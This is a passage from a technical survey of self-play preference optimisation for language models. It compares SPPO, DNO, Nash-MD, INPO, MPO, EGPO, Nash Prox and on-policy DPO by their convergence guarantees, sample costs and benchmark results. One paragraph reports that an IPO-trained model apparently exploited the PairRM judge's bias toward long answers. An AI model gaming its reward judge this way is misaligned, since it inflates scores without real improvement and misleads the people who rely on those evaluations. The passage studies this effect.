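Here p̂ is the estimated win rate against a few samples from the current policy. The exact target subtracts log Z_t, which SPPO replaces with η/2. This is accurate when η is small, but Wu and colleagues calculate that log Z_t is close to η when η is large and the responses are clearly ranked.

Under their theorem, the duality gap of the mixture shrinks as 1/√T if the model can fit every update exactly and η is proportional to 1/√T. The constant depends on the log-probability of the least likely response under the starting model, a quantity they describe in the proof as potentially large.

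### Three rounds

Wu and colleagues ran SPPO for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. They sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, judged the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
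| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |

Rosset and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 10.8. Three rounds of DNO raised its score to 22.6, and a separate run of six rounds with about ten times as many prompts reached 33.1. These were strong results for small models in 2024 but are now mostly of historical interest.

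They are also weak evidence for the theorems. The largest possible gap is 1, so the bound √(2L/T) is informative only when it is below 1. Even with the best step size, that holds after three rounds only against responses to which the starting model gave more than 22% probability, and after six rounds only against those above 5%. Hardly any full-length answer is that likely. SPPO's experiments also used η = 1,000, which makes the η/4 term alone 250. With that η, the loss's target for a response that always wins is e^500 times its previous probability. Training stops long before reaching that target, so the loss acts more like an ordinary policy-gradient step with the win rate as reward, a connection that Wu and colleagues also draw.

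DNO's runs were only partly self-play. Rosset and colleagues added a GPT-4-Turbo answer to each prompt's candidates, and by the third round only about a fifth of the new pairs compared two responses from the model being trained. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the candidates, giving each a score out of 6, so the runs did not test DNO on the cyclic preferences that motivated it.

SPPO is the better test because PairRM's preferences can be cyclic. But with PairRM as judge, the third-round IPO model beat the third-round SPPO model, so SPPO's last model was not an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers, and IPO's answers were longer. That would explain why GPT-4 ranked the SPPO model above the IPO model. SPPO's last model would still not be an equilibrium, because PairRM's preferences, including that bias, define the game SPPO was trained on.

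### Can one model stand in for the mixture?

Neither set of benchmark tables includes the mixture, the only policy that the theorems cover. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, and Rosset and colleagues rule out deploying it as impractical. That is true of a run with thousands of rounds, but a run with three rounds would only require keeping three sets of weights, so impracticality doesn't explain why nobody tested it.

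**Each policy beats the last.** Rosset and colleagues point out that an exact round guarantees

p(π_(t+1) ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

so the policy improves monotonically. The inequality is correct, but with cyclic preferences it isn't progress. In the even-cycle run above, every policy beats its predecessor, yet the policy from round 26, which is (0.20, 0.21, 0.60), beats the one from round 40 57% of the time.

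Rosset and colleagues also suggest deploying whichever policy does best on validation data. In the same run, the least exploitable single policy comes from round 5. The best reply to it wins 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the best reply to the mixture after round 40. A good checkpoint can therefore come fairly close to the mixture, but ordinary validation would not find it. The policy from round 40 looks best against an opponent that always returns response 2, with a 70% win rate, but it is the most exploitable policy in the run. In real runs, the choice also depends on the benchmark. In the six-round DNO run, the last model did best on AlpacaEval, while the second scored highest on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (7.42, against 6.97 for the last).

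A developer could distill the mixture by sampling responses from all the checkpoints and training one new model to imitate them. SPO's convexity assumption implies that one model can match the mixture exactly, which is true for a table of probabilities but not for a network of fixed size. If the mixture is π̄, the new model is π, and KL(π̄ ‖ π) = ε, the new model's duality gap can exceed the mixture's by up to √(2ε). Guaranteeing an increase below 0.1 requires ε below 0.005, summed over the whole response, although typical errors should increase the gap by less than this worst case. Cai and colleagues describe a reduction that makes each round's policy an average already, at least in games small enough to write down. For language models, distillation seems to me the most defensible option in theory, but none of these papers tries it.

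Averaging the checkpoints' parameters takes fewer resources than using the mixture of their policies, but it produces a different policy. Even for a simple table of log-probabilities, it gives the normalized geometric mean of the policies, while the theorem applies to the arithmetic mean. For checkpoints at (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), the mixture is (0.745, 0.255), but averaging the parameters gives (0.91, 0.09). In a neural network, the relationship between averaged parameters and averaged policies is even less direct. Fu and Xue's merged references improved their models, which supports merging for stability but isn't evidence that it finds an equilibrium.

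**Nearly transitive preferences.** If one response beats every other with probability at least 1/2 + Δ, the last policy converges when η is below 2Δ and no more than 2. The winner's probability then rises every round and tends to 1, because its advantage outweighs the drift that prevents convergence when preferences are cyclic. According to SPO's analysis, the mixture also converges faster in a similar setting, at a rate of about 1/T instead of 1/√T. This is the best-supported defence of using the last policy, and it probably covers many prompts. It is weaker where cycles matter, and Zhang and colleagues found that prompts without an overall winner became more common as they compared more responses. It also removes much of the reason to use these methods, because when there is an overall winner there is no mixture to find, and a reward model would often pick the same response.

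## Methods whose final policy provably converges

Averaging gives a guarantee for a mixture of models, while the individual policies may keep circling the equilibrium. Two changes to the update stop the circling. The first is a permanent pull towards a reference policy, which makes the regularised equilibrium attract the policies around it. The second is to compute win rates against a policy one step ahead instead of the current one, which can work even without a penalty. (The calculations in this section that name no source follow from the update rules and do not come from the literature.)

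### How a pull towards the reference stops the rotation

Suppose that the policy moves in infinitely small steps, and that the log-probability of each response changes at the rate p(y ≻ π) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), plus a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. If π* is the regularised equilibrium, then

rate of change of KL(π* ‖ π) = −τ [ KL(π* ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π*) ]

The preferences do not appear on the right-hand side because whatever one player wins, the other loses. They can move the policy around the equilibrium but not away from it. When τ = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so the policy circles forever in the even cycle. For any positive τ, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt).

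Real updates take steps of a finite size η:

log π_(t+1)(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ π_t) + constant

This rule, called online mirror descent, is repeated IPO with a partly refreshed reference (α = 1 − ητ) and a per-round penalty of 1/η, so its effective penalty is τ. Each finite step overshoots slightly, and the pull from the effective penalty has to correct for this. In the even cycle with win rates of 0.8, a policy near the uniform mixture converges only if η is below 2τ/(τ² + 0.03). That limit is 5 at τ = 0.1 and 0.66 at τ = 0.01, so the weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

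### How looking one step ahead stops it

In the even cycle without a penalty, a plain step moves the policy at right angles to its deviation from the equilibrium, so it ends slightly further out. An extragradient method corrects this by taking each step twice:

1. Take a trial step using win rates against the current policy.
2. Return to the starting point and take the real step using win rates against the trial policy.

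The trial policy has already moved part of the way around the cycle, so an update based on the second set of win rates moves slightly inwards, towards the equilibrium. An optimistic method saves work by reusing the previous round's win rates for its trial step. A proximal step uses win rates against the policy at which the step ends, so the developer has to solve a small game to find that policy.

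The table compares the four rules on the even cycle with η = 2 and no penalty. The last column shows how a very small deviation from the uniform mixture changes over 40 rounds.

| Update | Win rates measured against | Deviation after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | the current policy | about 10 times larger |
| Extragradient | a trial policy one step ahead | about 9 times smaller |
| Optimistic | a trial policy based on the last round's win rates | about 20 times smaller |
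| Proximal | the policy at which the step ends | about 10 times smaller |

### Nash-MD and mirror descent

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, relies on the pull alone. Each round has two steps:

1. Form the mixture π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Set π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp( η p(y ≻ π_mix) ).

Mirror descent starts from the same mixture but measures win rates against π_t. Using the mixture as the opponent too gives a short proof of the inequality

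KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The factor 1 − ητ comes from the pull, and 2η² is the cost of taking a finite step. The game itself adds nothing, because no policy has an advantage over π* in the regularised game. With the shrinking step size η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the final policy satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ² (T + 1) )

This bound does not depend on the number of responses or the smallest reference probability, which is unusual and valuable for language models. It is still loose, since at τ = 0.1 it guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after 80,000 rounds. A run that starts at the reference begins at most 1/(2τ) from the equilibrium, so the theorem gives a tighter bound than this only after about 16/τ rounds, or 160 here. The theorem also assumes exact win rates.

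The shrinking steps matter because, with a constant η, Nash-MD has the same resting point as IPO-MD with m = ητ, which is generally not the regularised equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues saw this bias in exact simulations, where Nash-MD's gap fell at a steady rate and then levelled off above zero.

In the regularised game, plain self-play with the mirror descent rule converges in its last iterate. Munos and colleagues did not expect plain self-play to do this, but they note that Shani and colleagues prove it for this rule, at a speed that depends on the inverse of the smallest reference probability. The guarantee has no practical value when a text has a reference probability of e^(−500), but it shows that convergence does not require the mixture opponent.

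### Which guarantee INPO has

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) is a language-model method that Zhou and colleagues describe as a minor modification of mirror descent. Their account contains two different guarantees. The theorem they quote in full concerns the average policy. With a uniform reference and n responses, it bounds the regularised duality gap of the average by

max(Bτ, 1) √( log n / T )

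where B limits how far any log-probability can move from the reference during training. Through this theorem, INPO also reaches an approximate equilibrium of the original game, but again only on average. In their comparison of methods, Zhou and colleagues also credit INPO with last-iterate convergence at a rate of about 1/T in the regularised game. So INPO's final policy has a guarantee only for the regularised game.

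The assumption behind B is easy to verify for exact updates that start at the reference. Win rates differ by at most 1, and the pull toward the reference multiplies old differences by 1 − ητ, so the log-ratios between policy and reference never differ from one another by more than 1/τ. B is therefore at most 1/τ, and the factor max(Bτ, 1) equals 1. Zhou and colleagues' objection that nobody has verified the assumption still holds for a neural network, which only approximates each update.

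### MPO: moving the reference

A fixed reference does not remove the regularisation bias. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), from Wang and colleagues, removes it by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. This resembles the fully refreshed reference (α = 1) that makes repeated IPO rotate, but repeated IPO refreshes after computing one best reply to the old policy. MPO first runs many updates against a fixed reference, so the policy approaches the regularised equilibrium before the reference changes.

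Suppose that each of these games is solved exactly, with ρ_k as the old reference and ρ_(k+1) as the solution. For any equilibrium π° of the original game,

KL(π° ‖ ρ_k) − KL(π° ‖ ρ_(k+1)) ≥ KL(ρ_(k+1) ‖ ρ_k)

Every refresh therefore moves the reference closer to the original equilibrium. The lopsided cycle, with its equilibrium at (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), shows the effect at τ = 0.1:

| Games solved | Reference | KL from the equilibrium | Best reply wins |
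|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.143 | 60.0% |
| 1 | (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) | 0.054 | 51.7% |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.38, 0.09) | 0.027 | 52.0% |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.31, 0.09) | 0.014 | 51.2% |
| 4 | (0.63, 0.26, 0.11) | 0.007 | 52.1% |

The divergence at least halves each time, but the best reply's win rate rises and falls because the policy spirals inwards. A developer who tracked only that win rate could wrongly conclude that the run had stalled.

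Within one regularised game, MPO's final policy converges linearly, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. For the original game, Zhou and colleagues list eventual convergence without a rate. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists a rate of about 1/δ² updates to reach a gap of δ. Both results apply to the final policy. The drawback is nested optimisation, because each theoretical update is itself a fitting problem that a neural network solves only approximately.

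### EGPO: a fast rate and online IPO gradients

Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, combines the pull with the trial step. Both steps start from π_t:

log π_trial = (1 − ητ) log π_t + ητ log π_ref + η p(· ≻ π_t) + constant

log π_(t+1) = (1 − ητ) log π_t + ητ log π_ref + η p(· ≻ π_trial) + constant

If η is at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses, then

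KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π* ‖ π_0) + 4σ² log(3n) / τ

where σ measures the noise in the estimated win rates, averaged over that noise. With exact win rates the second term vanishes and convergence is linear.

The step-size limit makes convergence slower than it looks. At τ = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 160 rounds with three responses and about 46,000 with a thousand. This dependence on the number of responses, n, seems to come from a loose inequality in the proof, which bounds how much changes in two policies can affect their win rate. Tiapkin and colleagues prove a sharper inequality that doesn't involve n. Substituting it gives a step-size limit of about 1/(τ + 2), and the tenfold reduction at τ = 0.1 then takes about 47 rounds for any number of responses.

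Smaller steps do not reduce the noise term in this bound. With a thousand responses and 100 verdicts to estimate each one's win rate, the term is about 0.8 at τ = 0.1.

With a uniform reference and a small enough τ, the final policy also approaches an equilibrium of the original game. Reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/(ηε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With three responses, the proof's constants give about 3,000 rounds for a gap of 0.1, compared with 220 for averaging with multiplicative weights. EGPO's bound is smaller only for gaps below about 0.005, and its main advantage is that it applies to the final policy.

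Zhou and colleagues also show how to run EGPO with online IPO gradients, without solving an inner problem. For each update they sample a pair y, y' uniformly from all responses and a third response y'' from the opponent, which is the current policy in the trial step and the trial policy in the real step. The loss fits the usual difference in log-ratio between y and y' to 1/τ times the difference between the outcomes of two comparisons, y against y'' and y' against y''. If the policy is a table of probabilities, one gradient step on this loss equals the theoretical step.

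Standard online IPO samples pairs from the current policy instead of uniformly. Both versions have the same resting point, but the standard version multiplies each response's update by its own probability, so a response with probability 0.001 moves very slowly. In simulations with exact gradients, ten responses and random preferences, standard online IPO still did not converge linearly. EGPO's lead was greatest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty tested. At larger τ, the version with uniform pairs, which is mirror descent, did about as well as EGPO. Nash-MD-PG converged only when τ was large.

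Because nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, Zhou and colleagues sample from the language model's current policy at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. This flattens the distribution but leaves it far from uniform, so the exact equivalence no longer holds.

### The theorem that covers online IPO itself

Tiapkin and colleagues analyse plain self-play policy gradient, without a mixture, trial step or second reference. Its gradients are the same as online IPO's up to a constant factor and clipping, so their theorem is the most direct evidence on whether online IPO reaches its fixed point.

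The theorem applies to policies with adjustable parameters, including some that share parameters across prompts. It depends on two constants. If the parameters move a distance d, the policy's probabilities change by at most Gd in total. The squared gradient is at least 2m times the remaining gap, apart from a small error, so the gradient cannot vanish far from the equilibrium. The key condition is

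τ m ≥ G²

With exact gradients, the regularised gap then shrinks by a constant factor per step. The condition is there because the opponent changes with the learner. Each step shifts the value of the best reply, and the penalty must be strong enough for the improvement to outweigh that shift.

When gradients are noisy, the step size must also shrink as 1/t, and the number of comparisons per batch must grow in proportion to t. On a fixed objective, shrinking the steps would be enough to average out the noise. Here the moving opponent adds an error proportional to the step size instead of its square, so a constant batch size leaves a permanent error in the analysis. Under these conditions, the gap of the final policy falls as 1/t with high probability. For a table of softmax probabilities, reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons. For a broader class of parameterised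 policies, it takes about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons.

Tiapkin and colleagues say that the minimum τ depends on the smallest reference probability in the softmax case. We can roughly estimate it when the equilibrium is uniform over n responses. For a table of probabilities, G² is 1/2, and m is at most τ/n near the equilibrium, so τ must be at least √(n/2). This minimum is 1.2 for three responses and 22 for a thousand. At τ = 22, the penalty keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities within 5% of its starting value. So for policies with many possible responses, the theorem guarantees convergence to a policy nearly the same as the starting model.

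Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether small values of τ make training unstable or only prevent the proof from working. Near the resting point of a table policy, small values of τ do not make training unstable. Let δ be a small error in the log-probability parameters. Under exact gradients and very small steps, its squared length shrinks at the rate 2τ Var(δ), where the variance is over responses drawn from the policy. The preference terms cancel again, so this holds for any τ above zero and for cyclic preferences. A similar calculation applies to online DPO at its own stopping point, provided that this point gives every response some probability. Both methods therefore return to their resting points after a small disturbance if the steps are small enough.

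This local result does not cover runs that start far from the resting point, practical step sizes, or neural networks, whose shared parameters can break the cancellation. It also does not guarantee fast convergence, since errors in very unlikely responses disappear correspondingly slowly. Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem does not cover online DPO, which has a global last-iterate guarantee only in special cases, such as Bradley-Terry preferences.

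Their own simulation used a neural network policy in a game with cyclic preferences. The gap oscillated for every baseline, including online IPO, which they read as evidence that the condition on τ is necessary. That conclusion is too strong, because a policy can spiral inwards while its gap rises and falls, as in the table for MPO. Online DPO diverged. The gap was measured in the game that online IPO targets, so online DPO's gap would generally have been above zero even if the policy had converged.

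### Nash Prox: a second, moving reference

To avoid the condition on τ, Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty of strength τ' that keeps the policy near a recent copy of itself. They solve the game with both penalties, move the copy to the solution and repeat. The total penalty, τ + τ', can be large enough for their self-play theorem, while the target remains the equilibrium for τ alone. This method always keeps the penalty toward the original reference, unlike MPO, which moves its reference and so reaches the original game's equilibrium.

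Solving a game exactly divides the divergence from the equilibrium by at least 1 + τ/(2τ'). With τ' = 10τ, the value used in the simulation, the factor is 1.05, and a tenfold reduction takes about 47 solved games. A larger τ' makes each game easier to solve but requires more of them. The total number of updates and verdicts grows with the required accuracy at the same rate as for plain self-play, for any τ up to 1.

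Nash Prox is the practical version. If h_ref is the usual gap between winner and loser relative to the reference, and h_copy is the same gap relative to the copy, the loss is

( (τ h_ref + τ' h_copy) / (τ + τ') − 1 / (2(τ + τ')) )²

This is online IPO with a larger penalty and a blended reference in which the copy has weight τ'/(τ + τ'), or 0.91 when τ' = 10τ. It is equivalent to raising α and τ together, which also damps the rotation in repeated IPO. Nash Prox updates the copy's weights as an increasingly slow moving average of the policy's, rather than solving each game before moving the copy. By Tiapkin and colleagues' estimate, the simulation covers only about three proximal steps, for which the theorem guarantees a reduction of about 14%. Nash Prox nevertheless had the lowest gap of all the methods tested, averaged over 25 random seeds, so the theorem explains the design better than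 the result.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights without a penalty

All the methods so far either keep a penalty or approach the original game through a series of penalised games. Optimistic multiplicative weights has no penalty at all:

log π_trial,t = log π_t + η p(· ≻ π_trial,t−1) + constant

log π_(t+1) = log π_t + η p(· ≻ π_trial,t) + constant

Each round needs only one new set of win rates, because the trial step reuses the previous set. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, and that after a burn-in phase its divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round. The theorem requires η times the largest preference margin to be below 1/2. In the even cycle, η must therefore be below 1.67, so the run with η = 2 in the earlier table is slightly above the theorem's limit, although it converges locally.

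The proof also requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. This full-support assumption holds in the even and lopsided cycles, but it is very restrictive because it implies that every response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium. It fails if we add one response that loses to the other three, or one that beats them all. With an even number of responses and no special structure in the preferences, it almost always fails, because an antisymmetric matrix of even size is usually invertible. A language model can output endless nonsense, so the assumption is false for practically every prompt unless the game includes only responses that the equilibrium would give some probability.

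An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2020) assumes a unique equilibrium instead, and it covers games with bad responses. Its burn-in time contains a factor of n^(4/ε), where ε is the smallest equilibrium probability. For a three-way cycle with a uniform equilibrium, that factor is 3¹², or 531,441. The corresponding factor in Chen and colleagues' bound is 1/ε⁶, or 729, though both bounds contain other constants.

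During burn-in, the policy oscillates and may settle for a while on a subset of responses, until a response that started with a tiny probability becomes likely enough to disturb it. A response that starts at probability e^(−500) and gains 0.1 in log-probability per round takes about 5,000 rounds to do this. Chen and colleagues also cite a result that the last iterate of such methods can converge arbitrarily slowly in some games with only two actions.

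Chen and colleagues tested their method on games with ten responses for table policies and a hundred for neural policies, and constructed most of the games to satisfy the assumption. The table version converged linearly on every matrix. The regularised methods, with a penalty of 0.001, levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty. The neural version also outperformed the other methods. Three methods that rely on nested optimisation, SPPO, MPO and the optimistic method ONPO, failed to converge with ten inner steps per update, even after extensive tuning, and took 3 to 10 times as long to run. ONPO's guarantee covers only the average policy. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test their method on a language model.

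### The guarantees side by side

In the table, δ is the duality gap, T is the number of updates, and "linear" means the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. INPO has two rows because its two guarantees cover different policies.

| Method | Target | Iterate covered | Rate | Win rates or gradients | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | regularised | final | 1/T | exact | sampling from a mixture of two models |
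| INPO | regularised; original with a small τ | average | 1/√T | exact | log-probabilities under the previous policy |
| INPO | regularised | final | 1/T | exact | the same |
| MPO | regularised; original with a moving reference | final | linear; for the original game, no rate or 1/δ² updates | exact | nested optimisation |
| EGPO | regularised; original with a small τ | final | linear; 1/δ updates | noisy, with a permanent error (exact for the original game) | two gradient steps, each with its own opponent |
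| Self-play gradient (online IPO) | regularised, strong penalty | final | linear if exact, 1/T if noisy | both; noisy needs growing batches | none |
| Proximal self-play (theory behind Nash Prox) | regularised, any τ up to 1 | final | about 1/δ updates for table policies | noisy, with growing batches | log-probabilities under a second reference |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | original, full-support equilibrium | final | linear after burn-in | exact | a second gradient step on stored win rates |

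### What the language-model tests measured

The language-model tests compared checkpoints by win rate. None of them estimated a duality gap or a distance from an equilibrium, so none measured convergence.

Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models with Nash-MD-PG and had PaLM 2 judge the results. The model with a mixing exponent of m = 0.125 beat the starting model 98.2% of the time, a reinforcement learning baseline 59.8%, and a model trained only against the starting policy 83.7%. The win rate over pure self-play was 59.2% at m = 0.125, 50.4% at 0.25, 54.5% at 0.375 and 49.9% at 0.5. This irregular pattern suggests that differences between runs account for part of the gain, so the evidence does not fully support their conclusion that values of m from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently outperform pure self-play.

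Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts from a safety dataset for ten epochs. For each method, they picked the two checkpoints that did best against the starting model, then compared all the chosen checkpoints with one another. EGPO's two checkpoints beat the starting model 76.9% and 77.4% of the time. Each range in the table covers a method's two checkpoints.

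| Rival | Rival's win rate against the starting model | EGPO's win rate against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Online IPO, near-uniform pairs | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Standard online IPO | 66.3–66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

The same preference model labelled the training data and judged the final comparisons, so the results apply to the game that the models were trained on. Standard online IPO lost at least 64.8% of its comparisons with EGPO, so its unregularised duality gap was at least 0.296. This does not show that it missed the regularised equilibrium, because the regularised game would also penalise EGPO for moving away from the reference. Zhou and colleagues list EGPO's two iterations per policy update as a limitation. All the methods trained for the same number of epochs, so EGPO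 got fewer policy updates from the same data.

The pairwise results fit a single ranking, with EGPO first, then MPO, Nash-MD, the two versions of online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and the starting model. Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of non-transitive preferences, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the starting model. This pattern departs from the Bradley-Terry model, but it does not form a cycle.

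In Tiapkin and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-4B, Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, and beat the starting model 94.3%. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing implementations. The lead over online IPO suggests that the second reference helps. But the judge was not the model that supplied the training labels, so Nash Prox may have won because it came closer to the equilibrium of the training game or because its responses suited the judge better.

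## How many comparisons are needed

Most of the convergence guarantees so far assume exact win rates, which would require judges to compare every pair of responses endlessly. A real run usually has only one verdict per pair and never sees that pair again. The verdicts are noisy, and the pairs needed to settle a question may rarely come up.

When two responses are closely matched, n verdicts on the pair determine the preference probability to within about 1/√n, so 400 verdicts give a margin of 0.05. Dividing by τ turns this margin into an error in the policy. At τ = 0.1, an error of 0.05 shifts IPO's target gap by 0.5, which changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of 1.6. The same error shifts DPO's gap by about 2, which changes the ratio by a factor of 7.4. Nobody collects 400 verdicts per pair, so a language model has to pool what it learns across prompts and responses.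 In the theorems below, this pooling happens through a limited set of features or policies.

### Coverage

Coverage is how often the sampling policy produces the responses that matter. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the starting policy returns the better one 1% of the time while the target policy returns it 50% of the time. A pair is informative only if its two responses differ. About 2% of pairs from the starting policy differ, compared with 50% from the target policy, so the starting policy needs about 25 times as many pairs to learn the same amount.

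*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* extends this idea to many responses by representing each one as a feature vector. The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number such that, in every feature direction, the target policy's variance is at most C times the sampling policy's. A large C means poor coverage. C is 25 in the two-response example, and it never exceeds the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the sampling policy.

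*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with a fixed dataset, the guarantees for plain DPO require data covering every policy that training could return, because DPO ignores the uncertainty in its estimated scores. A response that won its only two comparisons by luck can end up with a high probability. Pessimistic variants lower the scores of uncertain responses, and they only need data covering the target policy, which is the one they are trying to match. Online training has another defence, because an overrated response soon appears in new samples, where the judge can correct the mistake.

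### How on-policy DPO improves its own data

*Coverage Improvement* (January 2026) analyses online DPO run in rounds. Each round collects one verdict on each of n fresh pairs and minimises the DPO loss on those pairs alone, with the starting model as the reference. The last round's policy is the output.

The theorem assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Policies have the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θᵀφ(y)), where φ(y) is a known feature vector and θ holds the adjustable parameters. The target is the score-based policy from reinforcement learning with human feedback, which must belong to this class and lie within distance R of the starting point. The features must also vary in every direction under the target, and the worst coverage coefficient must grow smoothly with distance from the target.

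Let r_k be the distance between the parameters after k rounds and the target's parameters, and let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance r. One round gives, up to constants and logarithms,

r_(k+1)² ≈ C(r_k) / n

If the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to the target, the second batch comes from a policy with better coverage, so the same number of pairs produces a smaller error. The general bound on C(r), e^(2r), drops from about 22,000 at r = 5 to about 150 at r = 2.5. The error therefore shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the noise level of a single batch.

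To reach an error of ε, the total number of pairs is roughly

- on-policy DPO: the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε)
- any method that only samples from the starting policy, in the worst case: at least C(R)/ε²

The often-quoted contrast between log(1/ε) and 1/ε² thus applies only to the comparisons needed to make up for poor coverage. With C(R) = 10,000 and R = 5, and ignoring constants, on-policy DPO needs about 39,000 pairs for ε = 0.1, while the offline method needs a million. For ε = 0.01, they need 250,000 and 100 million. By then both totals grow like 1/ε², so the offline method continues to need 400 times as many pairs, a factor of C(R)/R².

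These formulas explain why fresh samples help, but they are no use for deciding how many comparisons to collect. With ten features and perfect coverage, the theorem's explicit constants alone give about 280,000 pairs per round. The first batch must also exceed C(R), which in the worst case grows exponentially with R.

The analysis suggests how to divide a budget of comparisons. If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, the first batch should be large because coverage is poor, the middle batches can be smaller, and the last should be large for precision. Another option is to draw half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance so that no response's score stays very uncertain. Two rounds are then enough, and the bound no longer depends on the coverage coefficient. Computing that distribution requires optimising over all prompts and responses, which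 is realistic only for small problems.

### The gains over successive rounds

In a summarisation experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, for five rounds, using labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. On-policy DPO improved a lot over the rounds, while DPO trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

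They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts with three methods. Preference distillation replaces win-or-lose labels with the reward model's probabilities and keeps the original reference. REBEL fits the policy's log-probability gaps to differences in reward and replaces its reference every round. Recalibrated REBEL also replaces the reference but subtracts the reward that earlier rounds built into the policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0.

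| Training | On-policy DPO | Preference distillation | REBEL | Recalibrated REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| Round 2 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| Round 3 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Round 4 | – | – | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Round 5 | – | – | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| Off-policy version | 41.3 | 36.5 | 33.9 | – |

REBEL's late decline fits the earlier result that a fully refreshed reference weakens the penalty every round, although the decline is only 0.9 points. DPO's gains shrink from 7.9 to 3.3 to 2.3 points, which is consistent with geometric convergence, but the gains of any method that levels off would also shrink.

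The experiments do not test the predicted saving in data, because the theorem compares methods that use the same number of verdicts. In the summarisation comparison, the off-policy run reused the first round's pairs while the on-policy run collected new ones every round, so the on-policy run used five times as many verdicts.

### Good responses that the policy never writes

On-policy sampling improves coverage only after the policy has sampled something informative. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how long this can take for online DPO with two possible responses, Bradley-Terry preferences, τ below about 0.087 and one pair collected per round. For some reference policies, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first ½ e^(1/(8τ)) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best achievable penalised score. That is about 134,000 rounds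 at τ = 0.01 and 36 billion at τ = 0.005.

The difficulty comes from combining a weak penalty with a rare response. At τ = 0.01, a score advantage of 1 multiplies a response's relative probability by e^100 at the optimum. The target policy may therefore almost always return a response that the starting policy writes once in a million attempts. Until the sampler produces that response, every pair in the two-response case contains two identical responses, so the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. Offline DPO has the same problem, so the problem is separate from the advantage of fresh samples over old ones.

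The remedy of Xie and colleagues, XPO, adds one term to online DPO. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference. The new policy minimises

c Σ log π(ỹ) + the DPO loss on all pairs so far

where c > 0 sets the strength of the bonus. The first term lowers the probability of the reference's typical responses, which leaves more for everything else. We can see why this counts as optimism by writing the policy in terms of its implied score r:

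τ log π(ỹ) = τ log π_ref(ỹ) + r(ỹ) − τ log Z

Here Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and τ log Z is the highest penalised score any policy could reach if r were correct. Lowering log π(ỹ) raises τ log Z relative to r(ỹ). Among policies that fit the verdicts about equally well, XPO therefore picks one that would improve greatly on the reference if r were correct. If the improvement isn't real, the next comparisons will show it.

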